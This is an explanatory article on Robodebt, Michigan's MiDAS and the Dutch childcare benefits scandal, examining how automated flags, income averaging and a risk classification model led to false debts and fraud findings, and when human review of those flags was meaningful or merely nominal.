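# Nominal Human Review in Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal

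## The three schemes and what human review means

Between roughly 2013 and 2019, public authorities in Australia (Robodebt), Michigan (MiDAS) and the Netherlands (the childcare benefits scandal) each wrongly accused large numbers of benefit recipients of owing money or committing fraud. In each case, a computer system produced flags, which mark a person or case as suspect before anyone has established an error. Each authority also kept officials somewhere in the process, but wrong accusations still went through.

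The role of officials differed a good deal across the three schemes. MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) made more than 20,000 fraud findings with no staff involvement. Robodebt started with officers working by hand, moved to an online platform designed to run almost without them, and took on contract staff when the platform failed. The Dutch model selected applications for officials to examine but never decided a case, and much of the Dutch harm began in investigations that officials had started themselves.

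### Robodebt

Australia pays income support to people who are studying, looking for work, or unable to support themselves because of age or disability, and the law ties the amount to what a recipient actually earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits, under the name Centrelink, and pursued overpayments. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law.

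DHS had compared recipients' declarations with tax office data for years before Robodebt. It treated a discrepancy between the two only as a reason to look further, since the recipient might not have been overpaid. The royal commission into Robodebt described this practice in its overview chapter, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year, DHS compliance officers received about 20,000 files with the highest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to supply more specific pay information before any debt could be raised.

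Robodebt reversed the order. DHS officials took the proposal to ministers in February 2015, and the government adopted it in the May budget, targeting 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13. Later budget updates added years up to 2017-18. The tax office figure now counted as the primary evidence of income, and the recipient had to explain any discrepancy online. Without an accepted explanation, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in question (income averaging), and DHS raised a debt from the result.

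The name Robodebt covers several versions of the scheme. In 2015 DHS ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff handled the cases, though they already relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. The automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), went to a limited group from July 2016. With the full release in September, the volume rose from around 1,000 recipients in the last part of the limited release to 20,000 notices a week. The online component worked so badly that DHS brought in large numbers of short-term and labour-hire employees to handle enquiries. Although more people were then working on Robodebt than its designers had planned for, DHS continued to average incomes.

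On paper, DHS accused recipients of owing a debt, not of fraud. The distinction was slight, because DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty to the debts. The commission pointed out that this penalty required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, and nobody had gathered that proof.

Robodebt ended through the courts. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the government would no longer base debts solely on tax office data. Shortly afterwards, in a case brought by a recipient named Amato, the Federal Court declared that such averaged data could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government promised refunds and settled a class action. The royal commission opened in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. According to the report summary in the commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as Robodebt used it did not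 produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) collects a tax from employers and pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. MiDAS handled both, so fraud detection was one of its many functions. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). It cost $47 million, and the state's technology department said it was designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

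The accusation was more serious than in Australia, because the UIA told people they had committed fraud and imposed penalties on top of repayment. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later sorted MiDAS's fraud cases by whether staff had taken part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts roughly 50,000 cases, involving about 40,000 people, between October 2013 and August 2015. More than 20,000 were auto-adjudicated, meaning that MiDAS made the fraud determination without staff. In about 28,000 others, the computer identified the case but there was "some level of staff involvement". The agency did not specify what staff did in these cases, which could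 be anything from a keystroke to a proper investigation. Michigan Public's *State review* gives a slightly higher total of 53,633 flagged cases from late 2013 to mid-2015.

In August 2015 the UIA ended auto-adjudication, in which MiDAS determined fraud without staff involvement, but it kept the system in service. A spokesman told Michigan Public that from then on trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information. The agency reviewed the auto-adjudicated cases in 2016 and began reviewing the staff-assisted ones in 2017.

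### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' registered childcare costs, with the share depending on their income. Parents receive the money in advance, based on their own estimates, and must pay the rest themselves and be able to prove it. The tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, pays and recovers the benefit, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the policy.

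In the spring of 2013 the media exposed a gang that had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits, and political pressure to catch fraud rose sharply. That year Toeslagen gained two separate ways to select parents' files for review.

One was the risk classification model, which scored new applications and changes for rent and childcare benefit every month and passed the highest-scoring ones to officials. It ran from April 2013 to November 2019. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), Toeslagen stopped using it then because the staff were needed for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Managers shut it down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law.

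The other was a team of officials, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), set up in the summer of 2013 to pursue people who organised fraud on a large scale. Its investigations often concerned childcare agencies, but *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, found that Toeslagen stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning, before anyone had investigated them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, but the committee found no figures to support the ratio. In the best-known investigation, CAF 11, the authorities concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

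The "all or nothing" rule then applied to any parent who came under scrutiny by either route. For any error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own share, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. The rule was Toeslagen's chosen reading of the law, not the product of an algorithm, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019. The cabinet introduced proportionate recovery that December. The committee reported a year later, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021.

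Accounts differ on how much of the harm the model caused. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* attributes tens of thousands of false fraud accusations to the algorithm. The benefits division's own figures suggest a smaller role. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications over its life, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Of the more than 80,000 people behind the selected applications, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal.

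The same study compared childcare files that the model had selected with files that officials had checked only because the benefit was large. Of the 500 files in each group, 146 of those the model selected and 145 of those with large benefits belonged to recognised victims. Being checked under Toeslagen's strict rules seems to have mattered a great deal, and how the file was selected rather little. The study comes from the organisation under criticism, though two outside professors supervised it, and it did not assess whether the selections were fair. Amnesty has a stronger case on fairness, because the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

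Victim status is itself an unreliable measure. About 44,000 people have received compensation, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim.

The Dutch case takes two rows in the table, one for each route.

| Scheme | Dates | Source of the flag | Human step | Consequence for the person |
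|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to November 2019; online from July 2016 | Discrepancy between tax office data and declared income | Staff in the 2015 manual version; as few as possible in the OCI; contract staff later | Debt with a 10 per cent penalty; deductions from benefits, debt collectors, loss of tax refunds |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | MiDAS | None in more than 20,000 cases; some in about 28,000 | Fraud finding, repayment and penalties |
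| Dutch risk classification model | April 2013 to November 2019 | Risk score | Officials decided every selected application | Delayed payment; benefit often lowered or stopped |
| Dutch CAF investigations | From 2013 | Officials' suspicion of a childcare agency | Officials throughout | Benefit stopped for whole groups; full years reclaimed |

### Fixed rules and a learning model

People often describe all three schemes as artificial intelligence. The notice *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* offered journalists experts in AI bias from RMIT, a university in Melbourne. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the Dutch model "based on Artificial Intelligence" in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

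The label suits only the Dutch model. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, established in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Robodebt applied rules that programmers had written. The royal commission called the system "extremely rigid" and noted that it would keep to its coded rules until people changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer, likewise said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". MiDAS also seems to have worked mainly by applying written rules. By far the most common reason the UIA listed for reversing fraud findings was an arithmetic method, the averaging of wages over a whole quarter.

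A reviewing officer can use payslips to show that an averaged income is wrong. With a risk score, the officer has no such calculation to check and can only examine the application from scratch.

### Where a person can stand in the process

A Senate committee, in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, listed five roles a computer may play in an official decision. It may make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome, guide an official through the facts and the law, or automate some of the fact-finding. These roles leave roughly three positions for the official.

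A person may decide every case, using information supplied by the computer. DHS worked this way before Robodebt, at least for the roughly 20,000 files a year that it took up. A person may instead decide only the cases that the system passes on, as Dutch officials did after software selected people for scrutiny. Or a person may formally approve an output whose content comes from the machine or the data. Robodebt's manual version came close to this whenever a recipient failed to reply, since staff ran the process but the debt came from the tax office figure. Michigan's auto-adjudication gave no role to a person.

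Knowing the position does not reveal whether the review was worth anything. An official who signs every decision may change none of them, and one who sees a small fraction of cases may examine those with care. Four conditions make the difference:

- Information: the reviewer can see the evidence behind the flag and can obtain evidence that might contradict it.
- Time: the caseload leaves room to weigh that evidence.
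- Authority: the reviewer may overturn the system's output, and the correction takes effect.
- Instruction: the reviewer's orders are to test the output, not to pass it along or send the person elsewhere.

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, authority and instruction to change the outcome. It is nominal when a person formally handles or approves a case but lacks at least one of these. The older Australian practice had elements of meaningful review, because officers could demand pay records from employers and were responsible for finding out whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, managers told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website, so even a capable officer on the telephone lacked the instruction needed for meaningful review.

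Missing information undermines human review when it keeps the official from reaching a different result, which has to be judged by what officials could see and do. The Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected an application or what score it had received, but they could still check the application against the legal requirements and telephone the parent. A reviewer who has never seen the score is also under less pressure to agree with it.

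A review that meets all four conditions protects people against wrong outputs but does little against a bad rule. A Dutch official with the complete file, enough time and full power to decide would still have reclaimed a year's benefit over a missing signature, because Toeslagen read the law that way and the courts agreed. Harm caused by law and policy needs a different remedy from harm that occurred because nobody reviewed the case or because the reviewer could change nothing. A single family could suffer more than one of these kinds of harm. A parent in a CAF investigation might lose the benefit because officials had stopped it for a whole group, and then owe back the full year's benefit because of the "all or nothing" rule.

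## How people were flagged

Robodebt and MiDAS both flagged people by comparing what they had declared with what their employers had reported. The two records often covered different lengths of time, and the arithmetic used to align them could create false discrepancies. In the Dutch case, a risk classification model selected applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones, and fraud investigators suspected parents because they used a particular childcare agency or, in two cases, held a particular nationality.

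### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australian employers report to the tax office what they paid each worker over the financial year, which runs from July to June, and the period in which the person worked. Employers could give the whole financial year as that period, so someone who had worked only from July to December could appear in the data as employed for all twelve months. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes what DHS did with this information.

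DHS averaged a recipient's income if they failed to explain a discrepancy, and also if they agreed with the tax office figure. The letter told people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, and some did so because the annual total was right. Nobody warned them that DHS would use their answer to raise a debt.

The system then divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period and calculated how much benefit the person should have received in each. Some rules tried to allow for individual circumstances, but the calculation still used the averaged pay. If the person had received more benefit than the averaged income allowed, DHS treated the excess as a debt.

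This example uses simplified rates. A person works for 12 of the year's 26 fortnights and earns $1,300 in each. In the other 14, they have no work, receive benefits and correctly declare zero income. The first $100 of income each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

- Pay for the year: 12 × $1,300 = $15,600
- Average per fortnight: $15,600 ÷ 26 = $600
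- Apparent overpayment per fortnight on benefit: ($600 − $100) × 0.5 = $250
- False debt: 14 × $250 = $3,500
- Debt with the 10 per cent penalty: $3,850

The recipient owes nothing. The employer reported the right total and the recipient made accurate declarations, but averaging moved $8,400 of wages from the fortnights the recipient worked to the fortnights they didn't. If the employer had given the exact dates of employment, the same calculation would have put $1,300 in each of the 12 working fortnights and nothing in the others, and found no debt. Averaging would also have produced no false debt for somebody who earned $600 every fortnight.

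Income averaging therefore suited people with steady jobs but failed those who moved in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who studied averaging for the royal commission, made this point in an article for Austaxpolicy. He noted that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide, so a single tax year can contain months of full-time study on benefit and months of full-time work. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford had warned about the flaw in 2017, when his first thought was that the government could not possibly have done this.

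The Social Security Act 1991 required a different calculation, based on actual fortnightly income. The benefit was meant to support people when they needed it, and someone who earned nothing in March needed help then, even if they had earned well the previous October. An annual total cannot show what a person earned in a given fortnight, so it cannot show whether DHS overpaid them in that fortnight. DSS's lawyers had raised this concern in late 2014, before the scheme began. In the preface to the final report published by the Tasmanian Times, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

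Before Robodebt, DHS used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their actual earnings. Robodebt made averaging the automatic fallback.

DHS soon used this fallback in most cases. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version. In these cases DHS gathered no new evidence between the flag and the debt, and treated the annual figure that had raised the suspicion as proof. The 76 per cent is not an error rate, since some of these people had steady earnings and some may have owed money anyway.

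Other faults arose because DHS launched the online system hastily. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it treated certain allowances and payments wrongly. It also failed to match some employers' names across the two sets of records, and so counted the same earnings twice. At the simplified rates used above, a recipient who earned and declared $400 in a fortnight would correctly lose $150 of benefit. If the system counted that $400 twice, the reduction would rise to $350, creating a false debt of $200 even without averaging.

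The large number of flags also rested on a mistake. DHS had found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in past years and seems to have assumed that they concealed hundreds of thousands of debts. Officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files from each of those years, and the commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. Robodebt was then used on the remaining files, where a discrepancy was weaker evidence of a large overpayment, and its method was less careful than the officers' reviews.

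### Quarterly wages in MiDAS

The UIA made a similar error over a shorter period. Michigan pays unemployment benefits weekly, but the agency's wage reports from employers were quarterly. It averaged a claimant's wages over the quarter and treated the result as evidence that the person had worked in weeks for which they had declared no wages.

Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, or $1,300 a week, and then loses the job. The worker claims benefit for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Dividing $6,500 by the 13 weeks of the quarter gives $500 a week, so the worker appears to have worked through those eight weeks and hidden $4,000 in wages. The same happens to anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter and claims benefit before the quarter ends, and the amount apparently hidden is larger if the job paid more. The method therefore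 made people look suspicious for using the benefit as intended.

By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in cases that staff had helped to decide. It attributed 72 per cent of the reversals, or nearly 5,000, to quarterly averaging, which the federal government had by then disallowed. Staff had therefore taken part in thousands of cases in which the finding was based on bad arithmetic. The percentage may not hold for the auto-adjudicated cases, which the agency reviewed separately.

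A mismatch could also arise when the employer's records were more exact than the claimant's. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin who had a part-time job while on unemployment benefit. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS flagged the mismatch and determined, without human review, that she had committed fraud.

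In a hypothetical case, a person in Martin's position earns $250 one week and $150 the next. She receives $400, divides it by two and declares $200 for each week. Each weekly figure is off by $50, but the two-week totals match. An official who added up the two weeks would have seen at once where the discrepancy came from.

Even a real overpayment does not establish fraud, because people make honest mistakes. The State of Michigan said of one group of reversed findings that most of the people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the agency found that claimants had not earned the reported quarterly wages during the weeks they claimed. Weekly pay records would have prevented this second kind of error, but not the first, because they don't show whether a claimant intended to commit fraud.

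### The Dutch risk classification model

Toeslagen's computer system prepared a draft decision on each family's benefit before the monthly payment went out. The risk classification model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1, which estimated the risk that the application contained an error, whether or not the applicant had done anything dishonest. Toeslagen's director told the data protection authority that the aim was to catch mistakes before parents ran up large debts.

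The model's training examples were at first mostly applications that officials had already checked by hand. Employees also proposed indicators, which are facts about an applicant or the childcare that might help tell correct applications from incorrect ones. The software tested these against the examples. Indicators that separated correct from incorrect applications well received large weights, and those with no predictive value were never used. In an example from the Dutch Ministry of Finance, if errors were more common among parents who lived far from the childcare, the model might set a threshold at 10 kilometres and raise the score of anyone beyond it. Paying only a small share of the childcare costs often raised the score sharply. Other indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the type of childcare, and whether the applicant had a partner. Some values lowered the score.

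Most applications scored very low. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. An application had to score on several indicators to come near the top.

Each month, Toeslagen selected as many of the highest-scoring applications for checks as its staff could handle, rather than every application above a fixed score. A parent's chances of being checked therefore depended partly on how other people scored and how many officials were free. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but it also cites a statement by Toeslagen that they checked practically everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 government analysis, places the 26,000 or so childcare checks between 2014 and 2019. That is roughly 360 a month, so 100 cannot have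 been the usual limit.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that selection led immediately to the suspension of benefit payments. According to the ministry, however, new applicants had to wait for their first payment, sometimes for several months, while existing recipients kept receiving the old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. Either delay could be serious for a parent with a childcare bill.

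One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and everyone else received a higher score. Toeslagen included the indicator because of the Bulgarian benefit fraud of 2013 and because, in its employees' experience, applicants without Dutch nationality found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. The government told Amnesty that asking about Dutch citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, reasonably, since a model that scores non-Dutch applicants differently distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike.

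The model raised the scores of non-Dutch applicants, but the data protection authority found that it had no indicator for lawful residence, which the law requires of foreigners who receive the benefit. This weakens the possible defence that nationality matters legally.

The nationality indicator gradually lost its predictive value, and Toeslagen dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018, but the imbalance remained. In one month of 2019, about 21 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applicants did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of everyone else. Other indicators could produce much the same result. One measured the time since an applicant's citizen service number had been activated, to estimate how long the person had been in the country. Over the years the government examined, the median time since activation was 2 years for the selected childcare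 applicants and 28 years for all recipients.

The government's analysis also compared the two groups on other characteristics, using averages from 2015 to 2019.

| Childcare benefit | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare requested | 147 | 57 |
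| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The fourth row shows the hours that the parent who works least would have to work. A figure of 147 hours a month is about 34 hours a week, an ordinary job, though it is high compared with the average. Couples can take turns looking after their children between shifts, but a single parent with the same job may need childcare for every working hour, and so can score high on this indicator with a correct application.

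According to the analysis, the pattern is partly demographic, since families with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That might justify giving them more attention, but it does not show that they made more mistakes. The ministry concedes that it cannot rule out bias in how the model worked or how Toeslagen used it.

The results of past checks influenced later selections. Once officials had dealt with the applications that the model selected, Toeslagen added them to the training examples. The model was therefore trained on more and more examples of the sorts of people it had already selected. Some of these examples may have been mislabelled. The ministry acknowledges that Toeslagen wrongly reduced benefits when parents did not send in documents, or when its own staff failed to record them properly. Such an application could then be used as a training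 example of an incorrect application and raise the scores of similar applicants.

As a partial counterweight, Toeslagen also checked randomly selected applications and used them as examples for the model. New data could also reduce an indicator's weight. The influence of the nationality indicator shrank as the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, but this correction was slow because it depended on accumulating data, and it took about five years. Toeslagen regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but it did not properly examine who was being selected until late 2019, just as it stopped using the model.

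### The FSV register

Tax authority employees could also record suspicions of fraud by particular people in a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). These entries, called signals, did not have to be based on a model, a calculation or a proven error. Colleagues who knew nothing of a signal's origin could still take it as a reason to distrust the person.

This was a particular danger at the tax authority, where employees exchanged and used data freely with no awareness of people's right to privacy, as the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie fraudebeleid en dienstverlening, a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, found. The government conceded in 2020 that the FSV had broken data protection rules and principles of good administration. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) recounts that the government later reached a similar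 conclusion about the privacy and security of the Risico Analyse Model, another of the tax authority's tools.

Toeslagen also gave the risk classification model's scores to a screening team that assessed signals of abuse and helped to open CAF investigations. It used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and to help decide whether to investigate people whose names had come up in work on terrorist financing. The tax authority had told the data protection authority that the scores did not select CAF cases and only added information to signals it already had. Even on that account, officials were using an estimate of mistakes on a form to help them judge suspicions of organised fraud.

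### The CAF investigations

The signals that started CAF investigations came from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority. They might concern a childminder with too many children or inaccurate records of hours, an agency with incomplete contracts, or repeated logins to different people's benefit accounts from one internet address.

Officials then looked up the parents connected with the signal. They typically requested the parents' addresses, incomes, children, bank accounts, dates of immigration and nationalities, including any second nationality. From 2014 they summarised the results in a "quick scan", which included a table showing how many parents held each nationality. Staff discussed the quick scans every two weeks and decided what to do next. They had no fixed criteria and relied mainly on their own expertise and experience.

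The tax authority said it had collected nationalities to see how homogeneous a group was. In its experience, organised abuse often involved people from the same surroundings, such as relatives, neighbours or people of one nationality. But an honest childminding agency may have similar clients, because parents choose childcare near home and recommend it to relatives and friends. Without a comparison with agencies that had done nothing wrong, the tax authority could infer very little from the homogeneity of a group of parents.

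In two cases from 2014, officials searched for everyone of a given nationality. The first, called Arena, started with false deductions for charitable gifts on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The tax authority suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, so Toeslagen retrieved data on 6,047 benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Even if all 150 people had been among them, they would have made up only 2.5 per cent of the group.

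The quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. The tax authority says it did not investigate the Ghanaian applicants further, although the data protection authority could not confirm this. It has since called the search disproportionate.

The other case, Beilen, started even smaller, when investigators noticed that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud were in use again. Toeslagen then looked up every Bulgarian who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013, found 363 people, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

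It is harder to establish how often nationality affected what happened to parents. The data protection authority read the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced the next steps. But officials kept no minutes before 2018, so this review does not cover the years when the CAF team was set up and the Arena and Beilen searches took place. The parliamentary inquiry did not examine the intentions of the officials involved. In June 2019 Toeslagen's managers ended requests for parents' nationalities for these investigations.

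CAF 11 concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Nextens reports that an Eindhoven agency discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, and that its complaint helped prompt the data protection authority's inquiry. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and judged it disproportionately harsh.

These parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used, so they had no mismatched income figure to explain and no score to challenge. The authorities never found proof of fraud by the agency's owner, and even that proof would not have shown that a particular family had claimed for childcare it never received.

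## What officers could see, decide and override

An official could stop a mistaken flag from becoming a false debt by finding out what the person had actually earned, or whether a family had used and paid for its childcare. Australian compliance officers did this routinely before Robodebt, and their older procedure is a useful standard for judging what came later.

### The older Australian review

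As acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn led the office that investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies. He described that procedure in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). DHS gave each selected file to a compliance officer, who could often explain the discrepancy without much trouble. The officer might search the business register and find that the company named in the tax data was the employer the recipient had declared under its trading name, or talk to the recipient and learn that the employer had given the tax office the wrong dates.

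If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sent the recipient a legal notice requiring payslips or other documents. If these didn't arrive or didn't settle the matter, the officer used DHS's statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer, and tried other third parties if the employer had none. The officer then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator.

DHS guidelines allowed officers to average the tax office figure only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real one. The guidelines also warned that averaging could produce wrong results and leave the officer with no evidence of a false declaration in any given fortnight.

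Officers therefore had the information, the authority and the instruction to check a flagged discrepancy. They also had time, because DHS pursued only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies it found each year. One fault in the procedure was that, for some time, DHS automatically added the 10 per cent penalty to most debts, including those that officers had investigated by hand. The law allowed the penalty only where a recipient had no reasonable excuse.

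### The pilot and the interim process

DHS tested the new approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. The first phase covered 1,000 people. Staff at one site averaged the tax office figure before speaking to the recipient and had the result ready for the call, while staff at a second site averaged it during the call. In the second phase, call-centre staff calculated the debts while the recipient was on the line and passed the harder calculations to a processing team.

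About 70 per cent of the pilot cases ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40 per cent of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office figure. So only about one person in five might have given staff any other information.

The royal commission thought these results should have alarmed DHS. It calculated that, at full scale, 60 per cent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. DHS instead noted that few people had appealed. Review officers had finished eight of the 45 appeals and had changed or set aside the decisions in seven, though mostly because of slight miscalculations.

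Some staff objected. One employee who worked on the pilot later wrote in The Guardian that managers told those who raised concerns to "resign, transfer or comply".

On 1 July 2015 DHS began what Glenn calls the interim process. Staff took about 100,000 discrepancies, the next riskiest after those officers had already investigated, and manually applied the approach that the online system would later automate. They stopped asking employers for pay records and replaced legal notices with a letter asking the recipient to phone within 21 days. If the recipient did not reply, or replied incompletely, the officer averaged the tax office figure and calculated the debt.

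An officer handled every file in the interim process. When a recipient did not respond, the officer only did the arithmetic. The officer could see that the evidence was an annual total, but no longer had the employer's records to compare it with or any instruction to look for them. The review was therefore nominal, even though a computer had not generated the debt.

Recipients who phoned fared better. Glenn pointed out that all of them spoke to a compliance officer who could listen to an explanation, make a judgement and enter the right figures. He thought that when DHS planned the online version, it had failed to see how much the interim process depended on those conversations. Two people with identical pay histories could be treated very differently because one had moved house and never saw the letter.

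### Colleen Taylor's warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and the help desk for compliance staff in early 2016, several months before the online system opened. She objected that the averaged figures would create debts where none existed. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor said this amounted to asking officers to commit fraud.

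Her warning is important partly because staff were still running the process when she gave it. An experienced officer, she reported that she could recognise a false debt, and sometimes had the evidence too, but was under orders to raise it anyway.

In January 2017, an anonymous, long-serving colleague made a similar complaint about the online version, telling a journalist that the system counted some income twice, included income it should have ignored and added penalties wrongly. The employee also said that officers could not check its results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of hearing about this, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist, none of which dealt with the incorrect debts.

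A media statement then dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect, even though DHS had recognised that it needed to add a manual check. The royal commission called the denial "specious" and treated the new check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The commission's findings make it hard to treat Taylor as a lone dissenter who had misunderstood her instructions, though they don't prove every detail of the employee's account.

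The same month, the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff in an email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debt. Taylor replied directly to Campbell in February. According to The Canberra Times, she described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns in-house, and told Campbell that she was "being misled". Taylor wrote that how compliance staff did all of these things had changed very dramatically over the previous 18 months.

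Taylor was right about this. From July 2015, officers no longer obtained pay records from employers, and they averaged income whenever a recipient failed to respond. The old guidelines had treated averaging as a last resort. DHS still matched the two sets of records in the same way, as Glenn accepted.

Senior officials met Taylor after her email and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change and that the scheme was expanding. It continued for more than two years after she left.

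### When the online system passed a case to an officer

The OCI, the online version released from July 2016, passed a case to an officer only when the recipient's response triggered one of its rules.

If the recipient did nothing, the system sent a reminder after 14 days. When the new deadline passed, it averaged the tax office figure and issued a debt notice, all without an officer looking at the file.

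If a recipient entered new information online, the system checked it against built-in tolerances for what DHS would accept as reasonable without further proof. Anything outside them produced what DHS called an "error". A compliance officer fixed the error if possible and returned the case to the system. Otherwise the officer assessed the evidence by hand and might ask for payslips. If the officer still found the recipient's figures unreasonable and nothing verified them, the tax office figure was used. The online process also stopped if a recipient denied having worked for a listed employer, and an officer was then supposed to phone.

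This threshold flagged implausible answers from recipients but not weak evidence from DHS. A casual worker who confirmed a correct annual total created no error because the two figures agreed, and neither did a person who never received the letter. These were the two groups whose incomes the system averaged automatically, so the people at greatest risk of a false debt were also the least likely to have an officer look at their case.

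The Ombudsman's office had at first worried that the threshold was too high and too few cases reached staff. DHS lowered it in February 2017, so that a case went to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had neither payslips nor bank statements, or might have received certain kinds of income that were harder to assess, such as allowances for expenses or compensation. Glenn was satisfied with this change. It helped people with complicated circumstances who responded, but when a recipient did not respond, the case still was not sent to an officer to examine the income evidence.

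The OCI also took over the decision about whether to apply the penalty. The law exempted anyone with a reasonable excuse for failing to provide information, and deciding what counts as reasonable normally requires some knowledge of the person. The system added the penalty if recipients answered no, or didn't answer, when asked whether any "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare income correctly. Someone who had declared everything correctly would naturally answer no. An officer reading the file might have found that the recipient had declared the income and DHS staff had failed to record it.

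Recipients could still phone or visit an office, but DHS had told its general staff to send them back to the website first, and many people's records carried a note saying the same. Staff were supposed to refer anyone who was struggling to a special compliance helpline, but DHS did not include the helpline's number in its letters until 20 January 2017. People therefore phoned the general lines, waited a long time and often reached somebody who did not understand the system.

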